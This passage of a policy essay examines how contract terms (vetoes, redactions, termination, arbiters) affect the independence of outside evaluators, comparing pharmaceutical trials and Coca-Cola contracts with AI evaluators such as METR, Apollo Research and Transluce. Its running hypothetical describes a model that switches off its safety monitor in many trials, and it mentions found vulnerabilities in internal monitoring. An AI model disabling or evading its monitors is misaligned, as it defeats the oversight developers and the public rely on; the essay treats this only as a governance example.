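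Schools had reason to be flexible. PsychiatryOnline's *Varying Standards Characterize Industry-Academia Relationship* (2005) reports that industry supplied about 70 per cent of the funding for clinical drug trials. It also reports that Mello wanted schools to share more information about their contracts so that they could agree on standards. Individual researchers may be more willing to sign than their employers. When Mello, Studdert and Clarridge surveyed 884 medical faculty, many were willing to accept sponsor control over the release of results. A university's contract office can therefore protect researchers from terms they would otherwise accept, as Dong did.

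Schools did much less to secure access to data. Duke Health describes a survey by Kevin Schulman and colleagues, published in 2002, which found that at the typical medical school only 1 per cent of agreements for trials run at several centres guaranteed authors independent access to all the trial data. The figure was 50 per cent for schools coordinating such trials. Most agreements did give researchers the data from their own site, but one hospital may have too few patients to show whether a drug works.

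### What trial protocols allowed and papers left out

Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues examined trial protocols, the documents that set out how researchers will run a trial, rather than surveying administrators about what they would sign. They studied 88 protocols that two Danish ethics committees had approved, 44 in 1994 and 1995 and 44 in 2004. According to a summary by Kasenda and colleagues, companies could have prevented publication in half of the trials. Of the 44 older protocols, 91 per cent restricted publication in some way, and none of the resulting papers mentioned the restrictions.

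Kasenda and colleagues then ran a larger study of 647 trials with industry involvement, which six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. The protocols of 456 trials mentioned a publication agreement. In 393 of these (86 per cent), the company could disapprove a manuscript or at least review it. Only 39 (9 per cent) put no constraints on the researchers' right to publish, and the rest referred to separate documents that Kasenda's team couldn't see.

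The 86 per cent figure and the 85 per cent of American schools that said they refused vetoes could both be true, because the 86 per cent includes rights of review as well as vetoes. Kasenda and colleagues had planned to count the two separately but combined them because the wording was so ambiguous. A contract that met Harvard's policy would therefore count towards the 86 per cent. Gøtzsche's figure of half is the better guide to how often companies could block publication, though it comes from a small sample in one country.

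The stronger result concerns disclosure. For 268 of the trials, the team could compare a protocol's publication terms with the published paper.

| What the protocol allowed | Paper reported a restriction | Paper suggested no restriction | Paper did not mention it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company could disapprove or at least review | 45 | 18 | 177 | 240 |
| No constraints | 1 | 7 | 20 | 28 |

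Nearly three quarters of the papers (197 of 268) did not mention the agreement. Another 25 suggested that the researchers had been free to publish, but for 18 of those (72 per cent) the protocol gave the company at least a right of review. Some authors may have meant only that the company had not interfered.

Companies also had influence through their employees, at least one of whom was a co-author on 67 per cent of all the papers the team found. Only 6 of the 268 trials had no company employee among the authors and indicated unrestricted rights in both the protocol and the paper.

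None of this shows how often companies used their powers, which Kasenda and colleagues say they cannot estimate. Researchers published 61 per cent of the trials with restrictions and 72 per cent of those without, but only 39 trials had no restrictions, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The protocols are also more than twenty years old, and practice may have improved since.

### Coca-Cola's contracts

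Few outsiders see a sponsor's contracts. In *Always read the small print*, Steele, Ruskin and colleagues (2019) analysed five contracts between Coca-Cola and public institutions in the United States and Canada. The contracts came from 87,013 pages that U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group Ruskin co-directs, received in reply to 129 freedom of information requests. The group investigates the food industry and is not neutral, but the researchers put the contracts online for others to check.

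Most of the publication terms were ordinary. In a contract with the University of South Carolina's research foundation, for example, Coca-Cola could remove its confidential information, delay publication by up to 120 days, and suggest changes that the researchers were free to reject. A university official wrote that Coca-Cola had "a substantial say" in how researchers ran such studies, but that the terms were typical for industry and did not bar publication.

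The terms on ending a study gave Coca-Cola more power. It could end the South Carolina study on 15 days' notice without giving a reason. A 2012 contract for a study of drinks and exercise at Louisiana State University required the researchers, if the study was ended early, to stop work, return all copies of Coca-Cola's data and hand over all their work, finished or not. Until they delivered their final report, they also needed written approval to publish, although the same contract said Coca-Cola would not be approving the content. Coca-Cola could therefore have ended the study before the final report and left the researchers with nothing to publish.

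Suppose the developer in the invented evaluation ends it after 120 of the 200 trials, when the model has switched off its monitor 19 times. Under the first Lambert agreement, the evaluator could publish a failure rate of 16 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 10 to 23 per cent. The full study would narrow that interval only slightly, to about 11 to 21 per cent. Under terms like those at Louisiana State, the evaluator would have to hand over the records of all 120 trials.

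Steele and colleagues found no evidence that Coca-Cola had used these terms to stop an unfavourable study. In its reply, printed in the BMJ (2019), the company repeated that it has no right to prevent the publication of results it funds. That fairly describes most of the publication clauses but leaves out the termination clauses. The five contracts predate the research principles Coca-Cola adopted in 2016, so later contracts may be better.

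The documents also show that researchers can negotiate. Coca-Cola's draft agreement with the University of Toronto would have let it "approve (or reject)" any communication about the grant or the related work. John Sievenpiper, the professor involved, called this very restrictive for a supposedly unrestricted grant, and Coca-Cola agreed instead that the two sides would consult each other in good faith. After the Olivieri case, Toronto had banned clauses that let sponsors censor results, yet Coca-Cola still proposed this one, and Sievenpiper objected to it himself.

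### What supports the clause from outside

University researchers can also point to rules that neither they nor the sponsor control. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, tells authors to avoid agreements that interfere with their access to all of a study's data or their ability to publish "independently when and where they choose". Companies want their trials in leading journals, so a researcher can argue that a contract giving the company a veto might keep the trial it is paying for out of those journals. The papers that Kasenda and colleagues examined show that editors have not always enforced such standards. Steele and colleagues propose that journals make authors attach their funding agreements so that editors and readers can check the terms.

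An AI evaluator that publishes on its own website has no journal editor to appeal to if a developer tries to veto a report. METR can adopt a policy against vetoes, but a developer that wants a favourable report doesn't need a journal to accept it, because the developer can quote the evaluator in a system card.

Leading medical journals require trials to be registered, so anyone can see when a registered trial's results never appear, even if a contract stops the researchers from discussing them. A 2007 US law also created a public database of results and requires sponsors of many drug and device trials to post summaries there, generally within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. A confidentiality clause cannot remove this duty. AI evaluations have no equivalent registry, and developers have no general duty to publish every outside evaluator's results.

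Outsiders can also check on public universities through freedom of information requests. Nobody could repeat Steele and colleagues' study with METR or Apollo Research, because private organisations don't have to answer these requests. The UK's AI Security Institute does, because it is part of a government department, but it may be able to withhold a developer's trade secrets and information it received in confidence.

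An evaluator could seek these protections by moving its work to a university, but some universities would refuse it. Stanford considers a project secret, and normally rejects it, if confidential data is so central that a team member without access could not participate fully. That describes much of METR's embedded work at Anthropic. Stanford can refuse such projects because its researchers have plenty of other subjects to study. An evaluator that wants to study what happens inside an AI company has to accept some secrecy, so it cannot adopt Stanford's rules unchanged.

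## Which contract terms would protect AI researchers' independence?

AI evaluators have begun to write their own terms, which accept more secrecy than Stanford would. In October 2026, METR set out its conditions for working with AI companies. It wants to publish quickly and to tell readers each project's scope, what the developer redacted and what other limits applied. It also wants staff to be free to share information within the agreed scope. The developer keeps control of redactions and access.

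METR probably accepts these limits mainly because it can't force a company to give it access, though some of what it sees should stay private anyway. It reports the limits, so readers can decide how far to trust its conclusions. METR has also published proposals for studying misaligned behaviour inside a company, whether the company's AI agents could get away with causing serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up research. Readers can compare these proposals with what a company allowed.

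Learning about a redaction tells readers less than one might hope, though, because companies redact harmless material too. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that some piece of evidence would embarrass the company. The company redacts all embarrassing evidence, and also 80 per cent of the rest because it is commercially sensitive. When the reader hears about the redaction, the chance that the evidence was embarrassing rises only to

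0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 24 per cent

If a strict contract meant the developer redacted only 10 per cent of the harmless evidence, the same news would raise the chance to 71 per cent. A redaction statement therefore puts much more pressure on a developer if the contract also limits redactions.

### What evaluators have asked for

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for much more than METR does. Evaluators would have full editorial control and could not accept payment that depended on their findings. Developers could redact only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. They would also have to protect evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits, and let them talk to staff one-on-one and to the board. The signatories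 include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, along with people from METR, Transluce and SecureBio, whose organisations would benefit from the terms.

The letter calls for a "time-limited redaction process". This limits how long a developer can take to choose its redactions, but not necessarily how long the redacted text stays secret, so a developer could choose them within a week and still keep the evidence private forever.

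The letter cites AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations, as an example of suitable terms. AEF-1 includes a checklist, which METR completed for its Frontier Risk Report. One condition is that the developer did not exercise "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest, such as staff who also work for the developer or a direct competitor.

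*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that these conflict-of-interest rules have many loopholes. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer that they don't work there. METR's November assessment of Anthropic included an evaluator who was discussing a job with the company, yet the checklist still recorded no simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what the checklist required. Scientific journals usually ask about earlier ties as well, and *PNAS*'s rule covers the previous 48 months.

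AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's ownership stake, but doesn't expressly bar the competitor from controlling them. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI's models and received investment from Anthropic in 2025. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. There is no evidence that either company has influenced Goodfire's findings, but these conflicts of interest would remain even if Goodfire were completely free to publish.

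Protection from retaliation has a longer history among researchers who test released models without the developer's help. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test their models in good faith. In 2025 they proposed standard flaw reports and company programmes to receive them, again with legal protection for researchers. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop at which many speakers supported these "safe harbors". One speaker, Deb Raji, listed the lack of protection against retaliation among the barriers AI auditors face. A promise not to suspend an account helps someone who already has access, but an embedded evaluator also needs the developer to grant access for the next evaluation.

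### What OpenAI has agreed to

OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with two embedded evaluators include several of these terms. One of them, Transluce, has editorial control over its report. OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, but Transluce can tell readers if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. If the two sides disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted findings.

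But Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. In effect, OpenAI can veto the publication of those findings. Under these terms, the hypothetical evaluator could tell the committee, but not the public, that the model switched off its monitor, and OpenAI would decide whether to release the model.

According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research's agreement lets OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". This wording is useful, although a developer would rarely give an unfavorable finding as its reason for a redaction. Apollo also negotiated the right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work, a right it calls essential to the pilot.

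EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo's public complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users, or whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Making this public helps readers, but it doesn't give Apollo the access it needs.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that developers and evaluators agree on access to systems, information and staff before the review begins. This would make it harder for a developer to restrict access during the review or stop evaluators from following up a worrying result. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove developers' specific safety claims. If the contract lists those claims, readers can see which ones the evaluator never managed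 to test.

### A set of clauses

The table combines these proposals with terms from university contracts. Lawyers would need more precise wording, and the time limits are only suggestions.

| Clause | Plain wording | Abuse it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | The evaluator decides whether to publish and what to conclude. | The developer blocks a damaging report. | The developer must rely on redactions to protect its secrets. |
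| Closed list of redaction grounds | The developer may remove only personal data, customers' confidential information, trade secrets and details that would help someone cause serious harm. It must remove as little as possible and give each redaction an end date. | The developer removes a result just because it is non-public. | The list may miss a real danger. |
| Written reasons | For each redaction, the developer states the ground and the harm it expects. | The developer labels everything "confidential". | Reviews take longer, and some reasons may themselves be secret. |
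| Deadline | If the developer has not objected within 15 working days, the evaluator may publish. | The developer delays until the model is obsolete. | A busy reviewer may miss a real secret. |
| Redaction statement | The evaluator may say that material is missing, describe its general nature and say whether the conclusions depend on it. | Readers mistake a partial report for a full one. | The description may give rivals a hint. |
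| Naming | The evaluator may name the developer and the model. For an unreleased model, it waits until release or for six months, whichever is shorter. | The developer avoids answering for a bad result. | Naming may reveal an unannounced product. |
| No silent exit | If a developer leaves after work begins, the evaluator may say so. | A developer drops out when the results look bad. | Fewer developers may take part. |
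| No retaliation | The developer will not reduce or refuse access because of a finding. If access ends early, the evaluator may publish what it has. | The developer punishes criticism or ends a study to bury it. | The developer may have to keep working with an evaluator it considers poor. |
| Payment | The parties fix any fee in advance, and the developer pays it whatever the result. | The developer rewards a favourable report. | The developer may pay for bad work. |
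| Open agreement | Either side may publish the agreement, except for security details. | The developer keeps its powers over the report secret. | Other evaluators will demand the same terms. |
| Neutral arbiter | A person both sides chose in advance reads any disputed text and decides within ten working days. | The developer judges its own redactions. | Another person learns the secrets, and someone has to pay for the arbiter. |

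The ban on vetoes works only if the contract also has a closed list of what the developer may redact. A developer that can redact anything non-public could remove every finding without vetoing publication.

A slow review disadvantages the evaluator under OpenAI's 2025 clause, but the developer under the deadline clause. Fifteen working days should usually be enough for the review. METR gave four companies one week's notice of its Frontier Risk Report and still had time to make minor corrections and add information they suggested, though the companies had already settled which non-public information METR could use.

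Disputed text should stay out of the publication until the arbiter decides, because nobody can take back a published secret, but the evaluator should be free to publish everything else on time. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could do part of an arbiter's job. It is independent of the company's managers, but it is part of the OpenAI foundation's board, and Transluce's announcement does not explicitly give it the power to overrule a redaction.

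The ban on retaliation is hard to enforce, because a developer can remove a critic and blame security or a change of priorities. Guaranteed access for a fixed period would be easier to check. The self-interested evaluator in the earlier example would cut a harsh sentence once the risk of losing access exceeded 3 per cent. If the contract guaranteed two years of access, worth 60 per cent of the total value of access, that threshold would rise to 7.5 per cent.

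No clause removes this dependence entirely. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) uses a four-level scale to rate ten African projects that evaluated AI. Projects that control their design and publication count as only partly independent if someone else can withdraw the infrastructure they rely on. By that standard, an evaluator of unreleased models would be only partly independent even with every clause in the table.

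A fixed fee doesn't stop a developer from hiring a friendlier evaluator next time. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, with the first money coming from the Frontier Model Forum. Since the forum represents those companies, evaluators would want to know who decides which of them gets paid. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that companies pay for evaluations but have no say in who carries them out. A contract alone can't achieve this, because the developer has already chosen the evaluator by the time they negotiate one.

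### Would the clauses have changed the known cases?

The next table shows how each clause would apply to OpenAI's right to approve METR's GPT-5 report, the silent exit option in the Frontier Risk Report, and Anthropic's redactions in November 2026.

| Clause | GPT-5 report | Frontier Risk Report | November 2026 redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | OpenAI loses its right of approval. | No change, because the companies could not block the report. | No change, because Anthropic's stated power was redaction. |
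| Closed list of redaction grounds | METR might have kept the background on its interim report. | METR might have kept some supporting details. | The effect depends on how much of the evidence was a trade secret. |
| Written reasons | OpenAI explains each cut. | The companies explain each cut. | Anthropic separates its commercial reasons from its safety reasons. |
| Deadline | OpenAI cannot hold up the report by staying silent. | Little change, because METR only gave notice. | Little change, unless the review caused delay. |
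| Redaction statement | The report itself lists what is missing. | Little change, because METR chose which cuts to mention. | No change, because METR already had this right. |
| Naming | No change. | METR can attribute findings that the companies could anonymise. | No change. |
| No silent exit | No change. | Readers learn whether anyone left. | No change. |
| No retaliation | METR has less to lose by resisting cuts. | METR has less reason to hold back. | METR has less to lose by resisting cuts. |
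| Payment | No change, because METR takes no payment. | No change. | No change. |
| Open agreement | Readers see the limits of OpenAI's approval right. | Readers see the full exit terms. | Readers see exactly what Anthropic could redact. |
| Neutral arbiter | METR could appeal against cuts. | METR could appeal against cuts. | METR could appeal against cuts. |

The eleven clauses would have changed METR's GPT-5 agreement much more than its report. Sato wrote that the redactions had no effect on METR's conclusions, so the report would probably have read much the same if METR hadn't needed OpenAI's approval. The approval right would have mattered if METR had found the model dangerous shortly before launch. Even with all the clauses, METR would have had only four weeks and would have relied on OpenAI's assurances about how it trained the model.

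A ban on silent exit might have added only one sentence to the Frontier Risk Report, saying that every company that started had stayed, but that would have been useful to know. Some companies might have refused to join on those terms, but they would have had to decide before seeing the evaluator's findings, whereas a company that can leave silently sees them first. Evaluators could also publish a list of the companies they invited, unless they had promised to keep the invitations confidential. If companies won't accept a ban, the evaluator could at least publish the number of departures.

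It is less clear that these terms would have changed the November redactions. Methods for faster research may well be trade secrets, so a closed list that protects trade secrets would have allowed at least some of the same redactions. An arbiter might have persuaded Anthropic to publish ranges or measurements without the methods behind them, but might also have agreed with Anthropic.

The end date for redactions could have made the biggest difference. If the redactions had to end after a year unless Anthropic could show continuing harm, outsiders might be able to check METR's reasoning in November 2027. That would be too late for anyone deciding now whether to slow AI development, but readers could see how well METR had interpreted the private evidence and use that to decide how much to trust its next assessment.

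Publishing the agreement would also settle whether Anthropic can redact any non-public information or only material in set categories.

### What developers might object to

Developers can refuse to sign, so even terms that protect evaluators perfectly are useless if they lead developers to deny access. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says its members use outside assessment "where appropriate", and Mowshowitz points out that nobody forced OpenAI to accept its embedded evaluators.

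Suppose four companies, each with one serious problem, would give an evaluator access under loose terms, and half of those problems would become public. Only two of the companies would accept strict terms, but both of their problems would become public. The public would learn of two problems either way. If the companies are otherwise similar, strict terms reveal more when the share of companies that would accept them is larger than the share of serious findings that would become public under loose terms.

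METR has published plenty of criticism under contract terms that protect its independence only loosely, so giving up much access to protect ordinary criticism would probably be a mistake. Nobody knows how often a finding that a model was too dangerous to release would be published under such terms. Loose terms can also help when a finding isn't published, because a company may fix a problem it hears about privately. But the companies with the worst problems may be the most attracted to loose terms, and their reassuring reports could mislead people more than no reports would.

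Developers have already accepted some of these clauses. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's embedded team, and OpenAI agreed that Transluce and Apollo could explain how redactions affected their conclusions. No developer seems to have publicly accepted end dates for redactions, a rule that silence counts as consent, a ban on retaliation or an outside arbiter, so these will probably meet more resistance.

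A developer might also worry that the closed list will miss something dangerous. The contract could allow an emergency pause of, say, ten working days for a serious unforeseen harm, and let the arbiter decide whether to extend it. The arbiter could also leak confidential information. To reduce that risk, the arbiter could work under rules like those in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) and read only the disputed passages and whatever is needed to understand them.

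Developers could reasonably ask for protection from bad evaluators too. They should be able to end an agreement over a security breach or serious misconduct, with the arbiter settling any dispute about the facts. Evaluators could agree to disclose jobs and consulting from the past 48 months, and to keep anyone negotiating a job with the developer off the project. This would close some of the loopholes Bak-Coleman found. However, *Key Institutional Considerations* notes that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain than financial ones. A company might fear that an evaluator wants AI development to stop, and the public might fear that an evaluator hopes to work for the company.

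An evaluator that can't get every clause should probably insist on the right to publish the agreement and to announce when work starts and why it ends. Using these rights would reveal very few secrets and make it harder for a developer to use its other powers unnoticed. If the invented evaluator could say only that it began testing a model in March and stopped in April at the developer's request, readers would know to ask what happened, even though they wouldn't learn about the 31 failures.

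## What could make developers keep to such terms?

A contract gives limited protection to an evaluator that needs the developer's permission to work. The developer rarely has to break a promise, because it can honour every clause until the agreement expires and then decline to sign another. If the developer did break a promise, the evaluator would have to sue a company whose next model it hopes to study. Any damages might be small, since they normally compensate for the evaluator's own losses, and an evaluator that can't publish a report loses little money. Most of the harm falls on the public, which has no contract to enforce.

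### Gyges's case against METR

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give evaluators such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access". He called this the key step in verifying any promise to slow down, and compared it to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered that METR could not play that role:

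- **Social ties.** METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.
- **Money.** METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free tokens, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder whose main backers have invested in Anthropic, supported the organisation METR grew out of. Its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. METR later received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded.
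- **Staffing.** METR has about 35 employees, and only some of them evaluate models. Anthropic has thousands.
- **Authority.** Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, and METR's staff know it.

The lack of authority is probably the most serious problem and the social ties the least, the reverse of Gyges's ranking. METR could weaken those ties by moving offices and hiring more people, but even an evaluator with no friends at Anthropic would need Anthropic's permission to be there. The funding argument is also partly conjecture, since Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving intended the RAND money for METR but admits there is no proof.

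METR's later publications are fairly good evidence against the charge of bias. Seven weeks after Gyges wrote, according to Brinsa, METR reported that Anthropic's private figures were less reassuring than its public claim that AI had "not yet" doubled the speed of its research. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research had found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring. An evaluator that cared only about pleasing developers would not have published either finding. But METR has admitted that its relationships affected how hard it contested redactions, so they may still influence smaller decisions.

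These publications don't rebut the charge that METR lacks authority, because the companies permitted them. METR had earlier said that it never meant to present itself as an auditor or as a source of "meaningful oversight or accountability", in a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. Gyges accuses METR of failing to correct Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors. METR's statement is only a partial defence against this accusation, because it concerned informal pilots with GPT-4 and Claude, not embedded work.

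### Auditors and bank supervisors

Financial auditors are an imperfect model of independence, because the companies they audit pay them. According to Tech Policy Press, Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. After Enron collapsed, Congress tightened auditing rules in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The table compares the position of US auditors and bank supervisors with METR's at Anthropic.

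| | Auditor of a listed company | Bank supervisor | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it | Independent directors | The government | Anthropic |
| Who pays | The company | A public agency | METR's donors, with free tokens from developers |
| Can the company end the work? | Yes, but it must hire another auditor and tell investors | No | Yes |
| What it can do about a problem | Refuse to approve the accounts | Order the bank to change | Publish its findings, subject to redactions |
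| What the public reads | The auditor's opinion, which the company cannot edit | Formal orders, but not examination reports | METR's report, without the redacted parts |

The rule on dismissing auditors would be especially useful in AI. A listed company is free to dismiss its auditor, but it must announce any change of auditor within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements over accounting. It must also ask the former auditor for a public letter saying whether the auditor agrees with what the company disclosed.

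Amodei's comparison with banking fits the access, but METR lacks the powers that make a bank supervisor's access useful. Banking is also an odd precedent for publication, because US rules generally forbid banks to disclose what their examiners found. The public accepts this secrecy because a supervisor can force a bank to fix a problem even if nobody else knows about it. METR can't force Anthropic to fix anything, so publishing is its main source of pressure. A redaction therefore weakens METR more than it would weaken a supervisor.

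Legal powers don't guarantee good supervision either. When the Federal Reserve reviewed the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, it concluded that its supervisors had found weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

### Rules for the auditors

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose adopting some of these protections. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence conclusions. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

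Standard terms matter because a developer that wants a veto needs only one evaluator to accept it. Suppose there are five suitable evaluators, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one accepts is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 per cent

If all five had to use the same terms, the developer could not go elsewhere for an evaluation, though it could still choose to have none.

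Brundage and colleagues also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees US audit firms. The government would approve its standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could also examine METR's conflicts of interest, a job Gyges wants METR to give to an accounting firm. It would have power over lenient auditors but not over developers that refuse to be audited. To put pressure on developers, Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI systems, especially for health and defence. A developer with a large government contract would then lose money if it dismissed its auditor.

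The proposals do less to get evidence to the public. Outsiders might receive only a summary or redacted version, while boards, executives and sometimes regulators would read the full report. Even with better rules on independence, auditors would still rely on what companies tell them. The paper defines four levels of assurance, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

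The paper's many co-authors include three METR employees and people from Apollo Research and Transluce. These organisations would gain work if governments adopted the paper's recommendations, but they would also face more scrutiny.

### Pooled funding

Tech Policy Press' proposal for a common fund would take the choice of assessor away from the developer. Each developer might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at mid-2025 spending levels. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. An assessor would still be paid if its report was harsh, and the developer it criticised could not hire a friendlier one next time. The fund would also rotate assessors between developers, give them a protected way to report interference, and support sanctions against developers that retaliate.

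The fund would still depend on developers to let its assessors in. The self-interested evaluator in the earlier example valued future access at 100 and a harsh sentence at 3, so it cut the sentence once the risk of losing access exceeded 3 per cent. If 40 of that 100 came from fees and the fund guaranteed them, only 60 would be at risk, and the threshold would rise to 5 per cent. For an evaluator like METR, which takes no fees, the threshold would stay at 3 per cent.

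A fund also wouldn't settle who may redact a report, and a company that disliked the fund's choices could stop contributing unless the law required payment. Lack of money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Anthropic plans to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on its work with Accenture, four times the top of the range proposed for a company's contribution, but Anthropic itself chose Accenture.

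Rotation also has drawbacks, because a new team needs time to learn how a company's systems work and few organisations can currently do this kind of evaluation. The fund would have to decide how much knowledge to give up to keep assessors from growing too close to one company.

### The White House Accord

Executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks that the two-page document sets out:

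1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these groups and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify.

None of the four layers includes publication. A company could satisfy the accord with an outside report that only its directors and staff read. Directors can order changes that METR can't, so a confidential report could still do some good, but the public would have to trust the board to act on it.

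The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, also identifies self-policing as one of the accord's basic terms. Still, a signatory that abandoned outside evaluation would break a public promise. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could use those meetings to agree on publication rights.

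A public promise can have some legal force even if the accord doesn't. US law bars companies from deceiving consumers or investors. If a developer announced that it had no veto over its evaluators and then blocked a report, a regulator or shareholder might have a case. Neither could easily complain about a clause they had never seen, which is another reason to publish the agreements.

### The UK committee's request

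On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's heavily redacted November assessment. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Byrne set a deadline of 4 December and also asked for the basis of each redaction. The missing material included indicators of algorithmic progress, detailed analysis of what might slow the company's research, and projections of future models' results. The committee was willing to receive it in another form.

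Anthropic answered Byrne by letter on the day of the deadline. It broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but refused to provide the missing material in any form. Byrne had asked for the basis of each redaction, but Anthropic gave one explanation for all of them. Byrne wrote back the same day to ask for a confidential copy, and said Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

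Commons committees have a formal power to demand documents, but they can't easily enforce it against people and companies abroad. In 2018, another committee obtained internal Facebook documents by ordering an American businessman visiting London to hand them over. It then published many of them, so Anthropic has some reason to worry about what a committee might do with a confidential copy. METR also has the full report, but it is based in California and its agreement with Anthropic restricts what it can disclose.

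Byrne could not compel Anthropic to answer within a week, but his letter led the company to accept in writing that its redactions make METR's work hard to verify. He could ask for the missing evidence only because METR had the right to tell readers that it was missing.

### Laws on publication

No law in the EU or the United States appears to give an outside evaluator of an unreleased model a general right to publish what it finds. Existing laws mostly require developers to disclose information themselves or to share it with a regulator.

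In the EU, developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Tech Policy Press notes that the code requires independent assessment in some circumstances. The developer reports the results to the EU's AI Office, but may have to publish only a summary, without commercially sensitive details. The Act also lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. A developer could not choose or dismiss those experts, though the Commission must protect the developer's trade secrets.

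California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers may redact trade secrets, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the original text for five years. These rules resemble the proposed contract clauses that require written reasons and redaction statements. However, the Act's rules apply to developers' own documents, so they don't stop a developer from blocking an evaluator's report.

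In 2025, US senators introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect employees and contractors who report dangers to regulators or Congress, even if their contracts forbid it. The Act would help an evaluator warn the government but not publish findings. An unpaid evaluator such as METR might not count as a contractor.

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to taking decisions about access away from the company, although it covers the largest online platforms and search engines, not unreleased AI models. Under Article 40, a national regulator decides which researchers may have a platform's internal data. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests and commit to publishing their results free of charge. The platform can object that a request would expose trade secrets, but the regulator rules on the objection.

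Under a similar law for AI, the hypothetical evaluator would apply to a regulator for access to the model that switches off its monitor. The developer could ask the regulator to protect its training method, but it couldn't refuse access on the grounds that it expected a bad result. The evaluator would have to publish the 31 failures because it would have promised to do so to get access.
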